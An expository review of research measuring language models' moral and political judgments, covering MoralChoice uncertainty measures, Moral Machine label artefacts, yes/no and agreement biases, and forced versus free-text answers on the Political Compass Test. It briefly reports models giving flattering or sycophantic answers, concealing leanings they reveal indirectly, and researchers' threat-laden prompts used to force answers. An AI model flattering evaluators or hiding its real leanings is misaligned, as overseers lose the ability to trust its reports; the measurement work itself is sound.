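In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave the better action a high marginal likelihood. The exceptions often involved cheating or deception in sports and games. Eleven of the 28 models preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game, perhaps because their training text contains many accounts of people doing so. Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's claude-instant-v1.1 consistently chose the better action. GPT-4's result is less impressive because GPT-4 had drafted these scenarios and had been instructed to make the better action the obvious choice.

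Six small models were much less certain than the rest in these easy scenarios, such as whether to run over a pedestrian. The two measures show different reasons for this, which a single uncertainty score would not have distinguished. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were certain within each question form but inconsistent between forms. Their answers changed with the order of the actions and with the template. The smallest Flan-T5 and the two smallest Bloomz models were consistent between forms but uncertain within each one.

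Like the three inconsistent OpenAI models, Cohere's command-medium and OpenAI's text-davinci-001 were sensitive to order under all three templates. A large majority of the 28 models were less certain under Compare than under the other templates. Scherrer and colleagues suggest this is because models see fewer questions of this kind during fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

In high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain. Seven were more certain: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, text-davinci-003, claude-v1.3, claude-instant-v1.1, Google's text-bison-001 and the largest Flan-T5. Their marginal entropy averaged .7, which the researchers interpreted as splits of about 80 to 20 and a clear preference in most cases. The average doesn't establish this, because complete certainty on 30% of the scenarios and an even split on the other 70% would give the same figure.

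The agreement between models is better evidence of real preferences. Across scenarios, the marginal likelihoods of GPT-4, the two Claude models and text-bison-001 had pairwise correlations of at least .75, which random answers wouldn't produce. All four, for instance, refused to help the mother die. None of them correlated above .28 with any of the consistent open-source models. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused this pattern. The largest Flan-T5 is a partial counterexample, because it was among the decided models even though Google had tuned it only on academic tasks.

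### Refusals and replies that fit no option

The rules could not classify about 1% of replies for most models, and more for the smaller ones. Refusals were rare in low-ambiguity scenarios, where only text-bison-001 refused, returning an empty reply to about 1% of questions. In high-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-3.5-Turbo, text-bison-001 and three small models had relatively high refusal rates. Claude-v1.3 sometimes replied, "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer."

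The refusal counts for small models are doubtful. In low-ambiguity scenarios, these models often began their replies with "I cannot", a phrase from the header, and continued with random text. The researchers didn't count such replies as refusals. In high-ambiguity scenarios, they did count short "I cannot" replies from small models as refusals, although some of these may also have been copied from the header.

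Scherrer and colleagues left invalid replies out of the calculation, and if a form had no valid replies, they set its likelihood to .50. These rules can distort the results for a model that refuses often. If it refuses nine times out of ten and answers "A" once, the form gets a likelihood of 1 and an entropy of 0, as if the model were certain. If it refuses all ten times in every form, it gets an average likelihood of .50, a QF-E of 1 and a QF-C of 1, the same as a model with no preference. This hardly matters at refusal rates near 1%, but it could matter at the much higher rates that Wightman and colleagues found in some newer models.

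A better solution is to treat refusal as a separate answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did this when it applied marginal action entropy to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3. All four models were fairly consistent under repeated sampling, and o3 varied the most. The paper's entropies are not comparable with those of MoralChoice because it used natural logarithms and three categories. An even split between two actions scores .69 on its scale, close to the score for an 80-to-20 split in MoralChoice.

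Small samples also distort the measures, because a handful of replies is often lopsided by chance. A model that chose at random would have an average QF-E of about .92 with ten replies per form and .83 with five, instead of 1. This makes models look slightly more certain in low-ambiguity scenarios than in high-ambiguity ones, though the bias is too small to explain the overall difference. One form can also differ from the others by chance. If the true probability in the invented scenario were .70 in every form, at least one of the six would still show three or fewer choices of action 1 about 6% of the time. The measures are more reliable when averaged over hundreds of scenarios.

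### Who chooses the forms?

The marginal action likelihood depends on which forms the researcher includes and how they are weighted. In the invented scenario, the A/B forms alone give .70, the Repeat forms .80 and the Compare forms .60. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to make this choice, since nobody knows how often users phrase a question in each way. Equal weights are a sensible default, but they don't represent real use. The scenarios are designed to resemble situations in which people ask a model for advice, but people seeking advice rarely ask for a one-letter answer.

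The method also assumes that all the question forms measure the same thing, which arguably isn't true of Compare. A/B and Repeat are about what the model would do, while Compare is about which action it prefers. A respondent with no preference can truthfully answer "no" to both versions of the Compare question, but the mapping function records those answers as firm choices of opposite actions. This lowers the consistency score. The 16 "no" answers in the invented scenario could have come from indifference as easily as from a bias toward the word "no".

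Questions in other formats differ even more in meaning. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models moral dilemmas and had them either choose among several actions or say whether they agreed with a single one. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that stood for sanctity (another name for purity), but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone. These answers are compatible, since a person can approve of one action and still prefer another. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the action that stood for authority but disagreed with that action when it was presented alone. An average over the two formats would hide both patterns, and for GPT-4o it would mix the answers to two different questions.

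Averaging can hide the largest differences between question forms when the result is near the middle of the scale. If the average over six equally weighted forms is .05, no single form can be above .30, so all six must favour the same action. An average of .50 could come from six even splits, three firm choices each way, or anything in between. A study that reports only averages therefore gives good evidence of consistency when scores are extreme, but none when they are near the middle.

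### Newer models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) report the closest replication on recent models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In late 2025, they gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, some slightly rewritten, to 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used the same six question forms with ten replies each, and turned off the models' reasoning features. A language model classified the replies that the matching rules couldn't place. Refusals and unusable replies together stayed below 5% for most models, with Llama 2 7B as the clear exception.

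Most of these models clearly favored one action in most scenarios, whereas uncertainty was widespread in 2023. For 19 of the 22 models, the median likelihood of the action that breaks a moral rule was below .5. Llama 2 7B still had many averages between .25 and .75, while those of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 clustered near 0 and 1. An average that extreme is possible only if all six question forms give similar results, so the newer models must also have been consistent across forms in those scenarios.

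Sauter and Schirmer kept only scenarios in which the original annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule. This may have removed some of the hardest cases, and it makes a direct comparison with the 2023 figures unreliable. But the selection can't explain the difference between older and newer models within their study, because all 22 models answered the same scenarios.

They also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people. On 60% of these scenarios, between 30% and 70% of the participants chose the action that breaks the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models' average probabilities of choosing that action were in the same range on at most 20% of the scenarios. This shows that the models' probabilities are poor forecasts of how people divide. The models may still be no more certain than a typical person, because a divided group can consist of people who are each quite certain.

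A model that answers consistently across the six question forms may still change its answers when the prompt changes in other ways. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short, morally irrelevant story, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before each MoralChoice scenario. They used only the A/B template, read the probabilities of the letters and averaged over both orders. In high-ambiguity scenarios, the stories shifted the averaged probability by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In low-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better action by up to 30 points compared with no story, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral story. Much of the largest shift therefore seems to come from adding any text at all. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion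 parameters, and the effects were smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1.

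## Moral dilemmas with renamed options and reversed yes/no questions

Scherrer and colleagues asked the models about every MoralChoice scenario in six question forms. A study of self-driving cars used only one form, and when two researchers re-ran it, they found that several of its conclusions depended on how the options were labeled.

### Whom should the car spare?

Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine experiment (2018) asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the same kind of dilemma to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B. The prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked the model to name the better one in a single word. In one example, the car either drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red, or swerves into a barrier and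 kills the man, woman and boy inside.

A program generated 50,000 of these scenarios. In each, the two groups differed in one of six main attributes: number, species (people or pets), age, social status, fitness or gender. The outcomes could also differ in whether the car swerved, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the signal.

Takemoto measured each preference with the *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is

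$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}}=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{elderly})$$

averaged over everything else that varies. If a model spares the young group in 70% of the age scenarios and the elderly group in 30%, the effect is +.40. An effect of zero means no preference.

Takemoto concluded that most models shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but held them more rigidly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the approach to newer models in 2024, again mostly with 50,000 scenarios. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still reports the rigid preferences as a finding about model morality.

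Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B. They sorted the replies by searching for text patterns and discarded any that didn't clearly choose a case. This left 79.77% of the replies, with 21,138 choosing "Case 1" and 18,747 choosing "Case 2". The effects were almost identical to Takemoto's. The model seemed to favour larger groups, the elderly, people of high status, fit people, men, passengers and people breaking the law.

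The discarded replies typically included sentences such as "I cannot choose between the two cases". The effects therefore describe only the scenarios in which the model chose. Llama 2 13B gave so many of these replies that Oh and Demberg left it out of the results.

### Swapping the labels and the descriptions

Oh and Demberg then changed the layout in two ways. In one version they swapped the labels, so that "Case 2" came first but the descriptions stayed where they were. In the other they swapped the descriptions and left the labels in place. The table shows how often the chosen outcome should change under simple ways of choosing, followed by the actual rates for four models. (These rates come from a later run with corrected scenarios.)

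| How the model chooses | Labels swapped | Descriptions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| By the outcomes themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same label | 100% | 100% |
| Always the same place in the list | 0% | 100% |
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% |

Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's result to a label preference, but it fits a position preference much better. Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive to swapped labels than to swapped descriptions, which none of the simple patterns predicts. Oh and Demberg suspect that lists in which the second label comes first are rare in training data. If so, the layouts that separate label bias from position bias may affect the answers themselves.

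A third change replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B then almost always chose "(B)" or gave an invalid reply, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. The reversal was unexpected because a model that always answers "(B)" isn't responding to age or gender, so all its effects should be close to zero. Oh and Demberg therefore checked how the program had generated the scenarios.

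### Attributes that went with a label

The program had distributed the attributes unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2. In the scenarios about number, Case 1 favoured the larger group 6,256 times and Case 2 2,086 times. Case 1 also favoured pets, the elderly, people of high status, fit people and men in about three quarters of the relevant scenarios. For two attributes, passengers against pedestrians and swerving against driving on, each label always had the same value.

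A little algebra shows how this creates false preferences. Let $q$ be the share of scenarios in which Case 1 favours a given group, and let $c$ be the probability that a model picks the first label whatever the content. The effect for that group is then

$$(2q-1)(2c-1)$$

With $q=.75$, the effect is +.50 for a model that always picks the first label and −.50 for one that always picks the second. If a model has no actual preferences, renaming the labels can therefore still reverse a whole set of apparent ones.

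In the original run, 53% of Llama 2's valid replies chose "Case 1". By the formula, a constant label preference of that size produces an effect of only .03 when $q=.75$. Any larger effects must have come from the content, or from a label preference that varied with the kind of scenario.

Oh and Demberg corrected the program so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either case, and ran eight models on the new scenarios. One version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, but most attributes now had a near-zero effect on its choices because the balanced design kept its label bias from looking like moral preferences. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences, though many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. For example, most of Takemoto's models had favoured less fit people over fit ones, but the new results showed no clear preference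 on fitness or on whether the car should swerve.

### Which preferences survived?

Four of the models also answered under 16 prompts, which combined eight layouts or wordings with the two pairs of labels. Llama 3.1 70B chose the same outcome under all 16 in 12.6% of the scenarios, Llama 3 8B in 1.3%, and the two smaller models almost never. This test is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of keeping its answer after each of 15 changes would keep it every time in only 21% of scenarios.

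To suppress refusals, one prompt told the models never to start a reply with "I". With the "Case" labels, adding this instruction changed 87% of Llama 2 7B's choices in scenarios where the model gave a valid reply both before and after, so it did much more than recover missing answers.

To test the attributes separately, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios per attribute in which only that attribute differed. They compared the answers to the original prompt, a changed prompt with "Case" labels, and the same changed prompt with letter labels, and counted a scenario as flipped unless all three agreed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average flip rate was 16% for species, 22% for number, 45% for social status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender.

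Random guessing would give inconsistent answers 75% of the time, since three guesses between two options all agree only a quarter of the time. The model's choices on gender were therefore close to guesswork, while its preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives were mostly consistent. Oh and Demberg compare Llama 3 8B's inconsistency rates, which ranged from 45% to 67%, with a chance level of 50% and conclude that it can't reliably distinguish any of the attributes. The correct chance level is 75%, so Llama 3 8B did somewhat better than chance.

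### Cases with a clear answer

For contrast, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios in which one case kills a group and the other spares it. With "Case" labels, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare the group 99% of the time on average, and Llama 2 7B did so 90% of the time. With letter labels, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 94%, but Llama 2 7B fell to 51% because it kept choosing "(B)". Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer under all 16 prompts in 65% of these scenarios, about five times its rate of consistent answers in the dilemmas.

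Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task but can't reason about several moral values at once. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that labels affect a model's answer more when its preference is weak, as in the earlier comparison of moral items with exam questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that unstable judgments were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases.

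Huang captures this in a formula for the probability of choosing an action under two versions of a question, one that favours the action ($p_+$) and one that counts against it ($p_-$):

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's leaning towards the action, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimates from separate ratings; $m$ is the size of the framing effect, and $s$ sets how gradually the choices change with the leaning. Suppose $m=.2$ and $s=.3$. With no leaning, the model chooses the action 66% of the time in one version and 34% in the other. With a leaning of .8, the figures are 97% and 88%. The framing is equally strong in both cases, but it reverses the usual answer only in the first. A model can therefore look robust on a questionnaire of easy items and still change its answers often on dilemmas.

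### When "no" endorses the action

Options called "yes" and "no" bring a further problem, because the words have meanings of their own. Suppose an accountant has discovered a fraud. If a model answers "no" when asked whether she should report it, it may favour keeping quiet or it may simply favour the word "no". Asking the reverse question helps to separate the two, as in this invented example:

| Question | "yes" | "no" | Probability of reporting |
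|---|---|---|---|
| Should she report the fraud? | .30 | .70 | .30 |
| Should she keep quiet about the fraud? | .40 | .60 | .60 |
| Average | .35 | .65 | .45 |

The first question alone suggests a strong preference for silence. The two together suggest a slight one, plus a pull of .15 towards "no".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used reversed questions in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans. A second experiment, with 474 new participants, used reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more than people did, and they also tended to answer "no" whichever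 action that answer endorsed. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception to this tendency to answer "no". People's answers stayed relatively stable across the rewordings.

The models showed the same two biases on everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the base model and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chat training is a source of the biases, at least for Llama.

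As with MoralChoice's Compare questions, answering "no" to both versions isn't always a contradiction. But people could also have answered "no" to both, and they mostly didn't.

Huang drew on Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas to measure the effect in newer models. He asked models either whether they approved of an action or whether they opposed it. When "yes" was printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an action when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its place in the list for 21. The total for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 74 points. Both models gave some unusable replies, so these figures are based on less data than planned.

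With its reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed a difference of only 8 points when the yes/no question was reversed, which could be chance. That test alone would have ranked it among the least biased models. But it was among the models that still favoured the affirmative answer after Huang balanced everything else, and with letters in place of "yes" and "no" this bias was 42 points. The model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing.

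Reasoning cut Sonnet 4.5's difference from 91 points to about 21. In GPT-5.6-Luna it left the yes/no difference almost unchanged but reduced the model's tendency to answer affirmatively from 42 points to 22. Huang also had most of the models state their decisions in their own words, without printed options, and had other models classify the replies. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% contained a clear decision, and the decisions agreed well with the models' separate ratings (median correlation .87).

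### Reverse-worded items

On a Likert scale, the corresponding problem is agreement bias. Psychologists check for it with *reverse-worded items*, where agreement indicates a low level of whatever the scale measures. For example, a two-item loyalty scale rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) might pair the forward item "People should stay loyal to their family even when it has done wrong" with the reverse item "People owe no loyalty to a family that has done wrong". The researcher subtracts the rating on the reverse item from 6 before averaging the two.

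| Respondent | Forward rating | Reverse rating | Reverse rating, rescored | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Adds 1 to every rating | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Takes 1 off every rating | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |

The bias cancels in the second and third rows. If both items had been forward-worded, the same two respondents would have scored 3.0 and 1.0. The bias cancels only partly when a rating reaches the end of the scale. For example, a respondent who tried to add 2 to every rating would give 4 and 5 and score 2.5. In the last row, a respondent who agrees with everything looks moderate, so it is worth reporting the averages for forward and reverse items separately.

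The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and MFQ-2 have no scored reverse items, and writing some would change their content. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items instead, but nobody has tested this yet. In their experiments, reversing the scale on every item didn't solve the problem.

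With reverse items available, Meyer and colleagues estimate a respondent's trait $\hat\theta$ and bias $\hat b$ from the average forward rating $\bar R_f$, the average reverse rating before rescoring $\bar R_r$, and the midpoint of the scale $m$:

$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(\bar R_f-\bar R_r),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(\bar R_f+\bar R_r)-m$$

For the second row of the table, these give a trait of 2 and a bias of +1, which is correct.

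In one study, 56 models answered 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. Their answers seemed highly consistent on scales with few or no reverse items, where Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how well a scale's items fit together, was .85 to .96. On scales that balanced regular and reverse items, alpha fell to about zero. None of the scales or tasks measured moral views, but the result gives reason to distrust a high alpha from a model on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

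### A pull to "agree" or a pull to "no"?

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that three models tended to agree with personality items whichever way the items were worded. They gave each model 50 items and subtracted the average of the rescored reverse items from the average of the forward ones. This difference, which is twice Meyer and colleagues' $\hat b$, was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, or about 0.75 and 0.3 points per rating. The average for about a million people was close to zero, though about 11% of them scored at least as high as GPT-4.

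Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the opposite and concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. He asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. A neutral version named the two answers, while other versions asked either a direct yes/no question or one beginning "Do you agree that…" or "Do you disagree that…". In English, the models answered "no" in the yes/no and "agree" versions more often than they gave the corresponding answer in the neutral version. All but one model also did this in the "disagree" version.

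His counts support a different reading. In the "disagree" version, "no" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent model would say "no" about as often as it answers "valid" in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first answer (such as "valid") 2,915 times when the question was neutral, but said "no" to "Do you disagree?" only 1,390 times.

Comparing "agree" with "disagree" avoids the neutral version. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so 50% of its answers would be "yes". The table uses Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

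| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is almost balanced. The cause might be the word itself, its place before "no" in the prompt, or trouble with the double negative in "no, I don't disagree". The neutral version may have misled Braun because it always listed the same answer first. If the models favoured the first option there, they would choose that answer less often in any other format, and the drop would look like a bias towards "no".

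Even without Braun's result, the evidence conflicts. Cheung and colleagues found that models were biased towards answering "no", while Sühr and colleagues found a bias towards agreeing. One reason is that the direction of the bias differs between models. Meyer and colleagues found both directions among their 56 models, so a study of three or four could easily include only models biased in one direction. These biases accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on a personality questionnaire, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

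The type of question probably matters too. In the same data, a model's bias was fairly stable across questionnaires but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. Chat training could discourage a model from answering "yes" to a dilemma, since that may endorse breaking a moral rule, whereas agreeing with a mild statement about its personality implies little. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models reverse-worded moral statements and reversed dilemmas.

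Some apparent agreement may also be a preference for answers that make the model look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) measured how far models' answers to personality questions shift towards desirable traits. For GPT-4, the shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 when all the items were reverse-worded, so wording explained only part of it. Reverse items wouldn't remove such a preference on a moral questionnaire. A model that favoured caring-sounding answers would agree that cruelty is wrong and disagree that it is harmless, and so would a model that cared.

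## The Political Compass Test: forced answers compared with free text

Reversed questions can expose a bias towards one answer, but they still require the model to choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire that researchers have often given to language models. They tested how models respond when the prompt doesn't insist on a choice and when it offers no options.

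### The test and its earlier uses

The test has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of these propositions, 29 are about personal social values, religion or sex. Many of the 29 are moral statements, such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral" and "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children", so the results are more relevant to moral questionnaires than the census experiment's.

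Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). The website keeps the weights secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed them by submitting answers and recording the scores. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item, and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 points for a social item.

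By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 articles that used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. One of the ten repeated each question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an option at random if the model never gave one. The other two articles let the models answer freely and used a classifier to sort the replies into "agree" or "disagree".

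### Without pressure, and with more of it

Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models each proposition and the four options, without telling them they had to pick one. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the Mistral-based Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0 and counted a reply as valid only if it chose a single option.

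Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the newer GPT-3.5 gave one. Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 6.5% of the propositions, Llama 2 13B to 45.2%, and the older Mistral, the most compliant model, to 75.8%.

The researchers labelled 100 of the invalid replies by hand. In 95, the model said it could not hold or express an opinion. But only six were plain refusals, while 63 argued for both sides of the proposition and 22 for one side. A string search that marks all of these as "invalid" loses much of this information.

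They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The second required the model to pick one of the four options, the third added "or I will lose my job", and the last added that the user's grandmother would die. The older Mistral gave 100% valid answers under every instruction, and the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%. The Llama 2 models complied with the two milder instructions but mostly stopped answering when threats were added. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions.

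Röttger and colleagues conclude that a model's answers depend on how the researcher forces them. But for this experiment they report only how many replies were valid, which doesn't show whether a threat changes the option a model picks.

### Ten ways to ask

The next experiment used only the two models that had complied best, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5, and included the threat about losing a job in every prompt. Only the opening question varied, with ten versions such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "How do you perceive the following proposition".

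Mistral's coordinates (economic first, then social) moved from (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions to (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" them to (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. Each shift is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. All the results were still left of centre and libertarian.

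Changing the wording of the question switched Mistral's answer between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also found that phrasing shifted scores significantly, while the usual text-generation settings had little effect.

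### Essays instead of options

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and gave the same two models ten prompts set in situations where people give opinions. For example, the model had to write a blog post, newspaper commentary or social media post about the proposition, or answer a podcast host, a reporter in the street or a survey interviewer on the phone.

Every prompt also told the model to take a clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of forced answer, one chosen from a list and one written out. The free-text prompts also dropped the threat and gave the model a human role, and either change could affect the answer.

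The researchers gave GPT-4 each proposition and text, and asked for a one-word label of whether the text agreed or disagreed with the proposition. They counted any other reply as "neither". Two of the researchers also labelled 200 of the texts by hand. They differed on five, which they settled with a third researcher. GPT-4's labels matched the hand labels for 99% of Mistral's texts and 100% of GPT-3.5's.

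For 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed in most of its free texts. Mistral did so for 23. No proposition moved from majority disagreement to majority agreement in either model. The free texts were somewhat more stable than the multiple-choice answers. Mistral took both sides of 10 propositions in free text and 14 in multiple choice, while GPT-3.5 did so for 13 and 23.

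### Too much agreement, or too much disagreement?

Such a one-sided shift could mean that the answer options lead models to agree when they otherwise wouldn't (agreement bias), or that models tend to disagree when they write essays.

In their free-text answers, the models disagreed with more propositions than left-wing, libertarian views would explain. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) classifies 36 of the propositions as right-wing or authoritarian and 20 as left-wing or libertarian. Someone who always took the left-wing or libertarian side would therefore agree with 20 of these 56, or 36%. In the hand-labelled sample, only 16% of the free texts agreed with their proposition and 79% disagreed, so the models were also rejecting some left-wing or libertarian statements.

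If that sample is typical, the free texts agreed with about 10 of the 62 propositions. Adding the 19 or 23 that switched gives about 30 agreements in the multiple-choice format, roughly two thirds of which disappeared in free text. A forced "disagree" was therefore a much better guide to the model's free text than a forced "agree".

The propositions that switched give a more mixed picture. Röttger and colleagues report the direction of the changes as percentages, which fit the following counts:

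| Model | Social propositions that switched | Of these, authoritarian statements | Economic propositions that switched | Of these, left-wing statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Both models scored as libertarian even in the multiple-choice format, so their agreement with authoritarian statements there was inconsistent with their overall scores. Agreement bias would explain it. But both models also scored as left-wing, and in free text they rejected several left-wing statements that they had accepted in multiple choice. A tendency to disagree in free text explains that better. Röttger and colleagues describe the economic changes as a shift to the right, but 4 of 6 propositions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other are weak evidence of a political change.

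In an earlier study in their review, GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the centre when the researchers negated the propositions. This is some evidence against agreement bias, which should have moved the score further left because most of the original propositions are right-wing or authoritarian. However, the researchers ran the negated version only once, and trouble with negated sentences could also move a score towards the centre.

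The demand for a clear stance can't be the only cause of the disagreement. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave the same propositions to six open models without making that demand in the free-text prompts. Llama 3 still agreed with the propositions more when it was shown the answer options, and gave more disagreement, neutral answers and refusals in free text.

Wright and colleagues measured the gap between formats with the *total variation distance*. For each proposition, they compared the shares of "agree", "disagree" and "none" in free text, $p^{(o)}$, with those in the closed format, $p^{(c)}$:

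$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_i\left|p_i^{(o)}-p_i^{(c)}\right|$$

In a hypothetical example, a model agrees in 80% of its closed replies and disagrees in 20%, while its free-text replies agree in 30% of cases, disagree in 50% and do neither in 20%. The distance is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, so half of the replies would have to change category for the two formats to match. All six models had smaller distances when they answered as a left-leaning person.

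The absolute wording of many propositions may be part of the explanation. Someone ticking a box may accept "All authority should be questioned" as roughly right, while someone writing several paragraphs can easily find an exception and may end up arguing against it. Neither study asked for essays on both a proposition and its opposite. These would help to separate the explanations, because a model with a general tendency to disagree would reject both.

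### Does forcing reveal an opinion or create one?

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, we can't draw conclusions about the model from that side. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) develops this argument for political tests. A forced format rules out a balanced answer, so the score can't distinguish a model with a liberal bias from one whose default choices happen to match liberal positions on those items. The left lean that many studies report may therefore be an artefact of the format.

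One reply is that training can teach a model to decline without removing its lean. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, uses forced comparisons on the grounds that models trained to appear neutral still reveal their associations when they have to choose. Of the 100 invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues labelled, 95 disclaimed any opinion and 22 argued for one side, so at least 17 did both, which lends this view some support. But the lean in those replies was visible in the text, so a researcher could have recorded it without forcing a choice.

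Better evidence of hidden leanings comes from *list experiments*, which survey researchers use for sensitive topics. One group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many it supports, while another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40% of respondents support the added statement, though none of them has said so directly. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applied this method to language models. The counts suggested that Claude Sonnet and Gemini approved of things they did not endorse when asked directly, especially mass surveillance. GPT-5's direct and indirect answers differed much less. Declining to answer can therefore hide a leaning in some models, but not necessarily in all. A count is also a constrained format, and a model that counts badly could appear to approve of something it doesn't.

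Social-bias tests provide another argument for forced answers. According to *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), when models are allowed to skip questions, their remaining answers show much the same preferences as when they have to choose. This supports the forced results more strongly for questions that models are willing to answer than for those they skip.

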